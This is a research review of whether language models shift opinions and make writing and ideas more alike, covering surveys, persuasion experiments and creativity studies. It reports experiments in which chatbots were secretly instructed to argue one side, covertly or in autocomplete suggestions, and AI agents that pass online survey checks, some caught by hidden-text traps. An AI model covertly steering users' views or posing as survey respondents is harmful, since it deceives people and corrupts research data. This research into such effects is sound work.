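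The available figures on opinion columns measure AI use, not the opinions expressed in them. Russell and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 4.56% of opinion pieces in three national American newspapers for AI use between June and September 2025, 6.4 times the rate for other articles in the same papers. It classified most of the flagged pieces as a mixture of human and AI writing. Researchers could compare the positions that individual columnists took on the same issues before and after they began using AI.

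The most direct before-and-after study covers social media. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, examined 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. To remove seasonal changes, they subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier:

effect = (winter − autumn, 2022–23) − (winter − autumn, 2021–22)

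They scored political slant from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by counting phrases that Democrats or Republicans favored in Congress in 2021, such as "gun violence" and "gas prices". After ChatGPT's release, comments by liberal-leaning authors moved left by 0.003, and comments by conservative-leaning authors moved right by the same amount. Hostility and toxicity fell slightly. If these results are right, expressed views moved further apart while the tone became milder, and a single sentiment score would not have shown this.

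But a list of phrases measures topics as well as views. A conservative who starts writing about gas prices gets a more conservative score even if their views haven't changed. Unlike 2021, the autumn of 2022 also included a midterm election campaign, so comments may have become less hostile because the campaign ended. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with earlier dates and found no comparable polarization, but they describe these tests only for slant, not hostility. Their data also end three months after ChatGPT's release.

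They also report that AI-assisted replies tend to echo the view of the post they answer. That finding relies on a GPT-2-era detector. It gave the average comment only a 28.6% probability of being human-written, although about three quarters of the study period came before ChatGPT. They counted the 30% of comments with the lowest scores as AI-assisted, and that group almost certainly includes many that people wrote in 2021. The echoing could therefore be a habit of people whose comments score low.

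Wang and colleagues caution that their results describe what people posted, not what they believed. A liberal who uses ChatGPT to write a more liberal comment may not have become more liberal.

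## Measuring change in what people believe

Text from before 2022 is a weaker baseline for belief than for vocabulary. The people who write articles, speeches and forum comments aren't a random sample of the public, and what they write isn't always what they think.

A before-and-after comparison could still work if the writers were unrepresentative in the same way throughout, but LLMs can change who writes and how much. Suppose the public is evenly split on a policy, but supporters post four times as often as opponents, so 80% of posts are in favor. If chatbots make writing easier for opponents, and they start to post twice as often as before, the share in favor falls to 67%, although nobody has changed their mind. AI also changes what a text reveals about its author. For example, the writers studied by Röttger and colleagues accepted paragraphs that made them look more extreme than their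 own writing did. To measure what people believe, researchers have to ask them directly.

### Surveys that began before ChatGPT

The better baseline is a survey that had already used the same questions with comparable samples for years before 2022. The General Social Survey (GSS) has done this in the United States since 1972, the World Values Survey in dozens of countries since 1981, and the European Social Survey since 2002. *Public opinion trends in American society* (Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues, 2026) explains why the GSS pays for a probability sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. An online panel that anyone can join is much cheaper, but nobody knows how its members differ from everyone else. If a survey switches from one kind of sample to the other, a change in the answers may come from the switch.

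These surveys have problems too. The GSS response rate fell from 75% in 1976 to 45% in 2024. A low response rate biases a result only if the people who don't respond would have answered differently, but sometimes they would. The American National Election Studies, a similar survey with an even lower response rate, missed the 2024 presidential vote by about 5.7 percentage points.

A recent change in how people answer the GSS also makes AI's influence harder to measure. The survey introduced online answers in 2021 and now combines interviews with web questionnaires. NORC, the research organization that runs it, advises users to warn readers that changes in 2021, 2022 and 2024 may reflect new methods as well as new opinions. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* provides separate weights for the interviews and the web answers from 2022 and 2024, which makes it easier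 to compare recent interviews with older ones.

The European Social Survey is switching from interviews to questionnaires in a more orderly way. According to its *Data Collection* page, a random half of each country's sample in the 2025–26 round speaks to an interviewer, and the other half fills in a web or paper questionnaire. From 2027–28, nobody will be interviewed. Because the split is random, the gap between the halves measures the effect of the method. If 52% agree with a statement in interviews and 48% on questionnaires, researchers can add 4 points to later questionnaire results before comparing them with old interviews. This correction assumes that the gap stays the same, and the 4-point estimate has its own sampling error.

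### Survey answers that AI wrote

A chatbot can now fill in an online questionnaire by itself or write a person's answers for them. Either way, the survey may record the model's output as a person's opinion. Druckman and colleagues cite the political scientist Sean Westwood, who built an AI respondent that passed nearly all the checks online surveys commonly use.

The best recent evidence on how often AI agents answer online surveys comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests caught many of the agents and hardly any of the people. One checks for typing that is too fast or too even for a human, and another hides an instruction in transparent text, which software can read but people can't see. Only 2.4% of the people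 surveyed in person failed at least one of the five tests. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6.0% at Prolific to 41.0% at Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk).

The correction for AI detectors on web pages works here too. Together, the five tests caught every commercial agent that ran with simple instructions. With a sensitivity of 100%, the AI share is

(6.0% − 2.4%) / (100% − 2.4%) ≈ 3.7%

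at Prolific, and 39.5% at MTurk. The Prolific figure comes from only 200 responses, and its failure rate was not significantly higher than that of the people surveyed in person. Both estimates could be too high, because people at home may paste text or look up answers more than people with a researcher nearby. But they could also be too low, because the tests may miss someone who answers most questions unaided and asks ChatGPT to word one reply.

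Another study found far less automation. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Andrew Gordon of Prolific and colleagues flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. Prolific funded the study and has not let outside researchers use its detection tool. Westwood says this means nobody can verify the result. The participants also had high approval ratings from earlier work. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood's warnings treat separate risks as if they were the same, though one of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

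It is useful to distinguish fully automated survey answers from those where people had help with wording, which may be more common. The AI agents that *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested varied, but they often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys that were not meant for them. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have done so for reasons other than using an LLM. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* compares LLM answers with answers people gave in three studies before ChatGPT, and finds the LLM answers more alike and more positive. Old text is a good baseline here because the researchers know what question each person was answering.

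AI-generated answers can change a survey's results. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people surveyed in person. Without the responses flagged for AI use, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. Some of the flagged respondents may have been people who use AI for surveys and sincerely approve of it, so the higher rating may reflect their own views rather than AI output.

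Surveys that choose their own respondents are better protected against fake participants. Pew Research Center selects home addresses at random and first contacts people by post, so nobody can sign themselves up. Researchers who let anyone take part have to look for fake participants afterwards. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research*, which reports that AI-generated responses affected a recent podiatry survey, lists warning signs such as email addresses that follow the same pattern. Even people who were genuinely invited can consult a chatbot before answering on the web. Face-to-face interviews are safer, but the European Social Survey is about to give them up.

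### Writing with a biased assistant

Even a clean survey can only show that belief has changed, and showing that AI changed it takes an experiment or something close to one. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues ran the first well-known experiment of this kind in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the rest had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue their text. The rest were split into two groups, and the researchers had secretly prompted the assistant to argue in one group that social media is good for society and in the other that it is bad.

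In a survey after the task, 45% of people who wrote with the favorable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. On the full answer scale, the favorable assistant moved opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced and reasonable. Even among those who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30% noticed its slant.

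Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for participants' opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to defend it. Random assignment still makes the groups comparable, but the study can't show which individuals changed their minds or whether the change lasted. Someone who has just written five sentences in praise of social media may also answer the survey to match. The assistant was deliberately one-sided, so its effect may be much larger than an ordinary assistant's.

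In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues reported two further experiments with a total of 2,582 people. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about 0.5 points on a 1-to-5 scale, on issues such as the death penalty. It also reports that warnings about bias made no meaningful difference, and that opinions moved even when people did not accept the suggested text. If so, reading the suggestions causes at least part of the effect.

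In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked at how this might happen. They reanalyzed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, so their study doesn't replicate the original result. They also interviewed 19 new participants while replaying each person's session. Several said that when a suggestion appeared while they were still working out a sentence, they stopped thinking about their own point to decide whether they agreed with the suggestion. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

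Data from the writing sessions fit that account. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, probably because they spent time reading its suggestions. Those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and those with the favorable one wrote more about keeping in touch with friends and family.

Bhat and colleagues also found that the more suggestions people saw on a topic, the more they wrote about it in their own words. This is weaker evidence, because the assistant continues whatever the person is writing, so someone who already intends to write about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between the two assistants avoids this problem because people were assigned to them at random. However, the analysis of what people wrote doesn't test whether those who took up more of the assistant's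 topics changed their opinions more.

### Covert argument and open persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot with most features of commercial chatbots and emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. 3,160 people entered the experiment after using the chatbot for four weeks.

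For the next eight weeks, 1,422 participants used a version of the chatbot that was secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It could do so only once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation offered an opening. The other participants used the normal version. At the end, the researchers assigned 632 people from this second group to have one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, and about four in five took part.

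Velez and colleagues counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in favor and every other answer as a vote against. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the vote by 1 percentage point in the chatbot's direction, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). A more sensitive index of three questions moved by 0.034 standard deviations after the covert argument, just enough to be significant on the researchers' preregistered one-sided test.

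One reason for the small effect is that many people in the covert group never saw the argument. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of them. The researchers then gave all participants an economics news story and suggested topics to encourage such conversations, but 40% of the covert group still never saw a mention. Political conversations with chatbots are rare. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by the AI company Anthropic, in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections.

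Rarity is only part of the explanation. Among people who received a covert argument because of the group they were in, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 0.36 from the open conversation. The covert version was brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People in the open group also answered the final questions straight after their conversation, while covert remarks were often older and could date from weeks before. Velez and colleagues cancelled another survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, so they don't know how much of the 21 points would have lasted.

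*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) includes a long follow-up. Participants rated British policy proposals from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. AI moved opinion by about 14 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did. The figure for elite debaters, some of them world champions, was 8.3 points, even though they had helped choose the issues, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000.

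AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost immediately, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had practiced against it. Conditions with more checkable claims per conversation were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

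Most of the effect had faded among people who answered again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which could be zero. AI had also raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

The 21 points are a change in the share of people on one side, while the 12.9 points are an average movement along a scale, so the two figures can't be compared directly. The open conversation about basic income, which produced the 21-point change, moved people by an average of 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or 12% of the distance from one end to the other. The two studies therefore found very similar effects from one open conversation. If the 21-point change faded as the British effect did, about 3 points would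 be left after five to ten months.

### Finding a small shift in a whole population

Suppose AI has reached 30% of the public and moved opinion among those people by 1 percentage point. Opinion in the whole country then shifts by only 0.3 points. If opinion is near 50%, a survey with an 80% chance of finding a difference *d* between two waves, using the usual 5% test, needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / *d*²

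respondents in each wave. For *d* = 0.003, that is about 436,000. The main sample of the 2024 GSS had 3,309 respondents, by NORC's count, which is enough to find a shift of about 3.4 points.

| Share of public exposed | Shift among those exposed | Shift in the whole public | Respondents needed per wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 point | 0.3 points | 436,000 |
| 100% | 1 point | 1 point | 39,000 |
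| 30% | 10 points | 3 points | 4,400 |
| 30% | 21 points | 6.3 points | 990 |

An ordinary survey could therefore detect the effect of open persuasion on nearly a third of the country, if the effect didn't fade before the next wave. It has no realistic chance of detecting the effect of covert persuasion. Real surveys also need more people than the formula gives, because their samples are clustered and weighted.

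A larger sample doesn't remove the other sources of error. If AI wrote 3.7% of the answers, and 80% of those favored a policy that half the public supports, measured support would rise by 1.1 points, almost four times the 0.3-point shift the survey is meant to detect. Prices, wars and elections also change opinion, so even with a perfect survey of 436,000 people, researchers couldn't attribute that shift to AI. And if chatbots push some people one way and others the opposite way, as the covert one did, the average may not change.

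A panel, which questions the same people in every wave, needs fewer people because most people's answers are fairly stable. If the correlation between a person's two answers is 0.8, the number needed falls by 80%, to about 87,000. Researchers can also compare changes among people who use chatbots with changes among those who don't. They then need to detect the full 1-point difference, which takes about 37,000 people. But chatbot users are not a random group, and their opinions might have changed differently even without chatbots. Giving chatbot access to a random part of the panel would solve this problem. Judging by the precision of the basic income experiment, such a trial would also need about 37,000 people to detect 1 point reliably.

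The next best method is to use staggered access. If a chatbot reaches some regions a year before others, for reasons unrelated to public opinion, researchers can subtract the change in opinion in the late regions from the change in the early ones, which removes any trend the regions share. But comparing four samples instead of two adds sampling error, so detecting an effect of 0.3 percentage points would take about 872,000 people in each sample.

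Outages are more useful for studying text than belief. When a chatbot goes down, people stop writing with it immediately, but anyone it has persuaded can keep the new opinion. Even a four-week interruption, such as Italy's block on ChatGPT in April 2023, would prevent only four weeks' worth of persuasion. If covert argument shifted the opinions of the people exposed to it steadily, reaching 1 point over eight weeks, the interruption would prevent a shift of half a point.

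None of the experiments by Jakesch, Williams-Ceci, Velez, Hackenburg and their colleagues measured a whole population, so they can't establish whether AI has already shifted public opinion. A long-running survey the size of the GSS would probably miss a real shift of two points, so a flat trend would be weak evidence that AI had no effect.

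## From similar writing to similar thinking

People can come to think more alike without any change in average opinion. If half the public rates a policy 20 out of 100 and the other half rates it 80, the average is 50. If everyone later rates it 50, the average is unchanged, but the disagreement is gone. The worry that AI is homogenizing thought is about this loss of variety, and most of the evidence comes from what people write. Sourati (2026) argues that differences in how people write reflect deeper differences in how they think.

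Getting from similar writing to similar thinking takes four claims:

1. AI-assisted texts are more alike than unassisted ones.
2. People who use AI also have more similar ideas, not just more similar wording.
3. Their ideas stay more similar when they work without AI.
4. The similarity spreads to people who don't use AI.

Each claim could be true even if the next one is false. Studies of LLM rewriting provide good evidence that texts become more alike, at least in style, but Sourati and colleagues report that the rewritten texts keep their core content. If so, people could write in similar styles and still express different ideas.

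### Experiments on stories, essays and ideas

In a 2023 experiment, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned on human feedback. Writing with InstructGPT made different people's essays more alike, but writing with GPT-3 did not. The increase came mainly from the text InstructGPT contributed. The parts people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so the experiment is evidence that AI can make texts more alike, but not that it makes people's ideas more alike.

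In a brainstorming study by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), ChatGPT users came up with more ideas than a comparison group, but different users' ideas were more alike, according to the summary in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024).

In the best-known experiment, from *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote short stories without help, with one story idea from an LLM, or with up to five. Lee (2026) tabulates the results in *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까* ("Why is writing done with AI all so similar?"). The 600 raters judged the stories in the five-idea group 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful than the unassisted ones. But stories within each AI group were also more alike, by 10.7% of the range of similarity scores among unassisted stories in the one-idea group and 8.9% in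 the five-idea group. If the unassisted scores ran from 0.80 to 0.90, for example, a 10.7% increase on this measure would be about 0.01.

These stories probably share ideas as well as phrases, because the LLM supplied plots. But this does not show that the writers think alike. Two people who accept similar suggestions will write similar stories even if their imaginations are as different as before.

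The effect is modest but has held up across later studies. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random score from the AI group would be higher than a random one from the unassisted group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The effect was strongest when the task limited the possible answers. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) gives the example of suggesting improvements to public transport.

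Many of the 19 studies scored similarity with embeddings. Phrasing and length can also affect these scores, so some of the 0.334 may reflect them rather than ideas. In other studies, human experts rated the variety of meanings, which is slower but measures ideas more directly.

AI help can also make ideas more varied. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people thought of ideas and then refined them with an LLM. When the LLM asked questions, the refined ideas were more diverse than the originals. Its suggestions tended to make ideas less diverse in the first experiment, but not in a follow-up. Whether AI makes ideas more alike therefore seems to depend on how it helps. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) adds that people might resist this effect if they had stronger reasons to be different. Unlike a volunteer in an experiment, a novelist or an advertiser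 might lose something by submitting the same idea as a stranger.

### When people work without AI again

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether the similarity lasts. They randomly assigned 61 students to do creative tasks for five days with or without ChatGPT. Everyone worked without it the day before, the day after and about a month later. One daily task was to list unusual uses for an everyday object. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the ideas in each group.

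| Day | Never used ChatGPT | Used ChatGPT on days 2–6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, no ChatGPT | 0.36 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Days 2–6, average | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Day 7, no ChatGPT | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Day 30, no ChatGPT | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

Most of the gap closed as soon as the students lost access to ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues emphasize the part that remained, and conclude that ChatGPT "boxes human creative capability in the long run". The data are too limited to support that conclusion. The day-30 result comes from one object, a sponge, and about 30 people per group. The difference was also twice as large on day 30 as on day 7, which is odd for an effect that should fade, and may be noise. Liu and colleagues report it as highly significant, but each idea belongs to many pairs, so a test that treats the pairs as independent would exaggerate the certainty. On the other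 daily task, inventing product features, the two groups scored nearly the same on day 7 (0.60 and 0.62).

Kumar and colleagues ran two larger, parallel experiments with 1,100 participants in total. In one, participants thought of uses for three objects in turn. GPT-4o gave some participants seven ready-made ideas per object and others seven strategies for finding ideas, while a control group got no help. After playing the video game Snake for a minute, everyone worked alone on a new object. The clearest lasting similarity was among the ideas of people who had received strategies.

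This looks like influence on how people think, since the participants had to apply the strategies themselves. But GPT-4o based the strategies on SCAMPER, an established brainstorming technique, and teaching it to a whole class might also make the students' ideas more alike. The participants also took the test only minutes after the AI helped them.

De Rooij and Biskjaer pooled the few studies that tested for a lasting effect and found signs of one, but they call this evidence preliminary. It also conflicts with *Deflecting the Value Compass*, in which the narrowing had disappeared by the next unassisted task. A month-long follow-up with several hundred people and several tasks would do a lot to settle whether the effect lasts.

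### People who only read AI's ideas

Most people probably read more AI text than they ask for, so its influence could reach people who never use a chatbot. The podcast studies make this plausible for individual words, but the largest direct test of ideas found greater diversity rather than homogenization.

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which more than 800 volunteers looked at example uses for an object such as a tire and then added one of their own. Some examples came from ChatGPT and the rest from earlier participants in the same condition, so ideas could pass from person to person. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, participants' ideas were more diverse than when none did, and their diversity grew faster, but the ideas were no more creative. A small number of AI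 examples had no clear effect.

One likely reason is that people who see only each other's ideas start to repeat them, while ChatGPT brings in ideas from outside the group. That benefit might disappear if every group drew on the same outside source for years. The volunteers were also unusual, since many came from online forums about AI or writing and from a newsletter for creative professionals. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that reading AI text necessarily makes people's ideas more alike.

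### Scientists who use AI

The evidence about science covers many more people, but most of it is about a different kind of AI. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year and received almost five times as many citations as those who didn't. But samples of AI papers spanned a 4.63% narrower range than samples of other papers, measured by the "diameter" of their embeddings. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

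The researchers could identify AI use in papers from long before ChatGPT because they were looking for AI as a research method, which authors usually name. They trained BERT, a language model, to recognize such papers from their titles and abstracts, using papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. The model relied on terms like "neural network", and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. The most used methods in these papers included older statistical ones, such as support vector machines. A chemist who asks ChatGPT for a research question usually doesn't mention this in the abstract, so the classifier would miss that kind of use. The study's results for the period since 2023 are preliminary.

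The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't mean that the range of science as a whole shrank by that much. Papers that share any method, such as electron microscopy, may well cover a narrower range than papers in general. Repeating the measurement for a few other methods would show how much of the gap is specific to AI.

The choice of topic within a subfield probably explains much of the gap. The choice of broad field can't explain it, because the gap appears in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of some 200 subfields. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cluster where data are plentiful, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding made almost no difference. A biologist with a large protein database can train a neural network, but one who studies the origin of life may have little data to train it on. Both may think as independently as before.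 The advantage in output could also reflect which scientists take up AI. The researchers still found the advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but say they can't fully establish cause and effect.

Evidence on chatbots in science is more limited. Liu Xia (2026), in *AI与人* ("AI and people"), describes a study of more than 400,000 papers in which authors became more productive after ChatGPT's release and their papers became more alike in content and style. LLMs could have caused this, but so could a rush of researchers into the same new topics. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) finds that AI-generated research ideas cover a narrower range than human-written papers in 11 of 12 fields, all except mathematics. Such ideas could narrow science if many researchers let AI choose their questions. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*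 (2026) cautions that this is evidence about current tools, and that more capable systems might deliberately vary their assumptions and methods.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Even a small effect could grow if it fed back into the models. People learn from LLMs, and developers then train new LLMs on what those people write and prefer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this loop could leave a population with shared false beliefs that new evidence would hardly change.

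In their mathematical model, a group of people tries to estimate an unknown number, and each person regularly makes a new, imprecise measurement. An AI combines everyone's estimates and reports the result. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier estimates. They therefore count the same measurements again and again, and become more confident than they should be. With one AI and *N* − 1 people, the group becomes certain of a wrong answer if

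(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI's. A value of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. With 100 people, lock-in happens if both values exceed 0.1, which seems a low threshold.

But the result depends on how trust changes with the size of the group. If the AI gives each of the 100 people a weight of 1/100, the left side of the formula equals λ₂, and lock-in happens only if people trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows. Nobody has measured these values for real users and chatbots.

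They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, each playing a person with an opinion on a topic from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. Another copy played a trusted authority, which read all the opinions and reported a summary. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. However, the same LLM played every person, was instructed to consult the authority, and received no new evidence. AI systems can also converge without human beliefs to amplify. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems, without retraining, repeatedly described and redrew their own images until only bland stock pictures were left.

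Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT's models through another website over one year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how closely related they were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. The diversity of these concepts fell over time among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend in diversity turned downward at each of the three model updates they could test, as the hypothesis predicts. When they followed the most active 1% of users, all six of their measures pointed to lower diversity after updates. Only two of these results were significant, and the result for their main measure was not (*p* = 0.07).

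A model update could change people's messages for other reasons. For example, if a new version were better at writing campaign slogans, more people would ask for them. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't sure what caused the drops and call for randomized experiments. The messages also show what people ask a chatbot about, which can differ from what they believe.

Feedback doesn't have to reduce variety, either. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, modeled writing style, not ideas. In their model, an author's style settles at

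(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × the LLM's style

where λ is the pressure to conform. Suppose two authors would naturally use a certain phrase in 10% and 30% of their paragraphs, the LLM uses it in 50%, and λ is 0.5. The authors end up at 30% and 40%, so the gap between them is half as large. If developers keep retraining the LLM equally on both authors' text, its own rate settles at 20%, and the authors end up at 15% and 25%. The gap is still 10 points. Sharing one LLM halved it, and retraining only changed where the authors ended up. In the same model, LLMs that adapt to each author can preserve more of the difference.

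### Different chatbots and people who resist

People who use different chatbots may still converge, because the chatbots give similar suggestions. Dolan describes a study in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. Individual models did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but their answers resembled each other much more than people's did. Making the models more random produced nonsense. The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity* reports a similar finding from Liwei Jiang and colleagues, who found that models sometimes gave identical phrases.

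Varying the instructions given to an AI may work better than varying the model. *Creative homogenisation*, by readysaltedcode, describes a 2025 study that gave an AI several personas with different cultural backgrounds and ways of thinking. Plot ideas from any one persona were very similar (average cosine similarity 0.92), so the variety had to come from using several personas. Varying the instructions helps only if people do it themselves or developers build it in.

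People may also resist AI's influence. Liu Xia reports that the anthropologist Alberto Acerbi sees new small-scale cultures emerging even as globalization reduces the number of languages, and adds that more people now avoid words that sound like AI. The decline of "delve" is consistent with this. But it is much easier to delete a word that sounds like AI than to notice that an idea came from a chatbot, so resistance may protect people's style more than their thinking.

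### Influences older than AI

Similar influences also affected people's thinking before 2022. National broadcasters gave millions of people the same news every evening, and search engines still show people who ask the same question many of the same pages. It is uncertain how much this made people think alike. Qiu and colleagues review research on recommendation systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites. Some experiments found that these systems create echo chambers, others found that they don't, and reviews of the evidence have reached no firm conclusion.

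Text from before 2022 was written by people who already had search engines and social media. The difference between old and new text reflects what AI added to those influences, minus whatever it replaced. Most laboratory experiments instead compare AI with no help at all. Suppose people's ideas have an average similarity of 0.30 without help, 0.34 after a web search and 0.36 after using a chatbot. The chatbot raises similarity by 0.06 compared with no help, but by only 0.02 for someone who would otherwise have searched the web.

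Few experiments include both comparisons. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes one by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues, in which people sketched design ideas with the image generator Midjourney, with Google Image Search, or without help. Designs made with Midjourney were less varied than those from either other group, and people often copied parts of the generated images.
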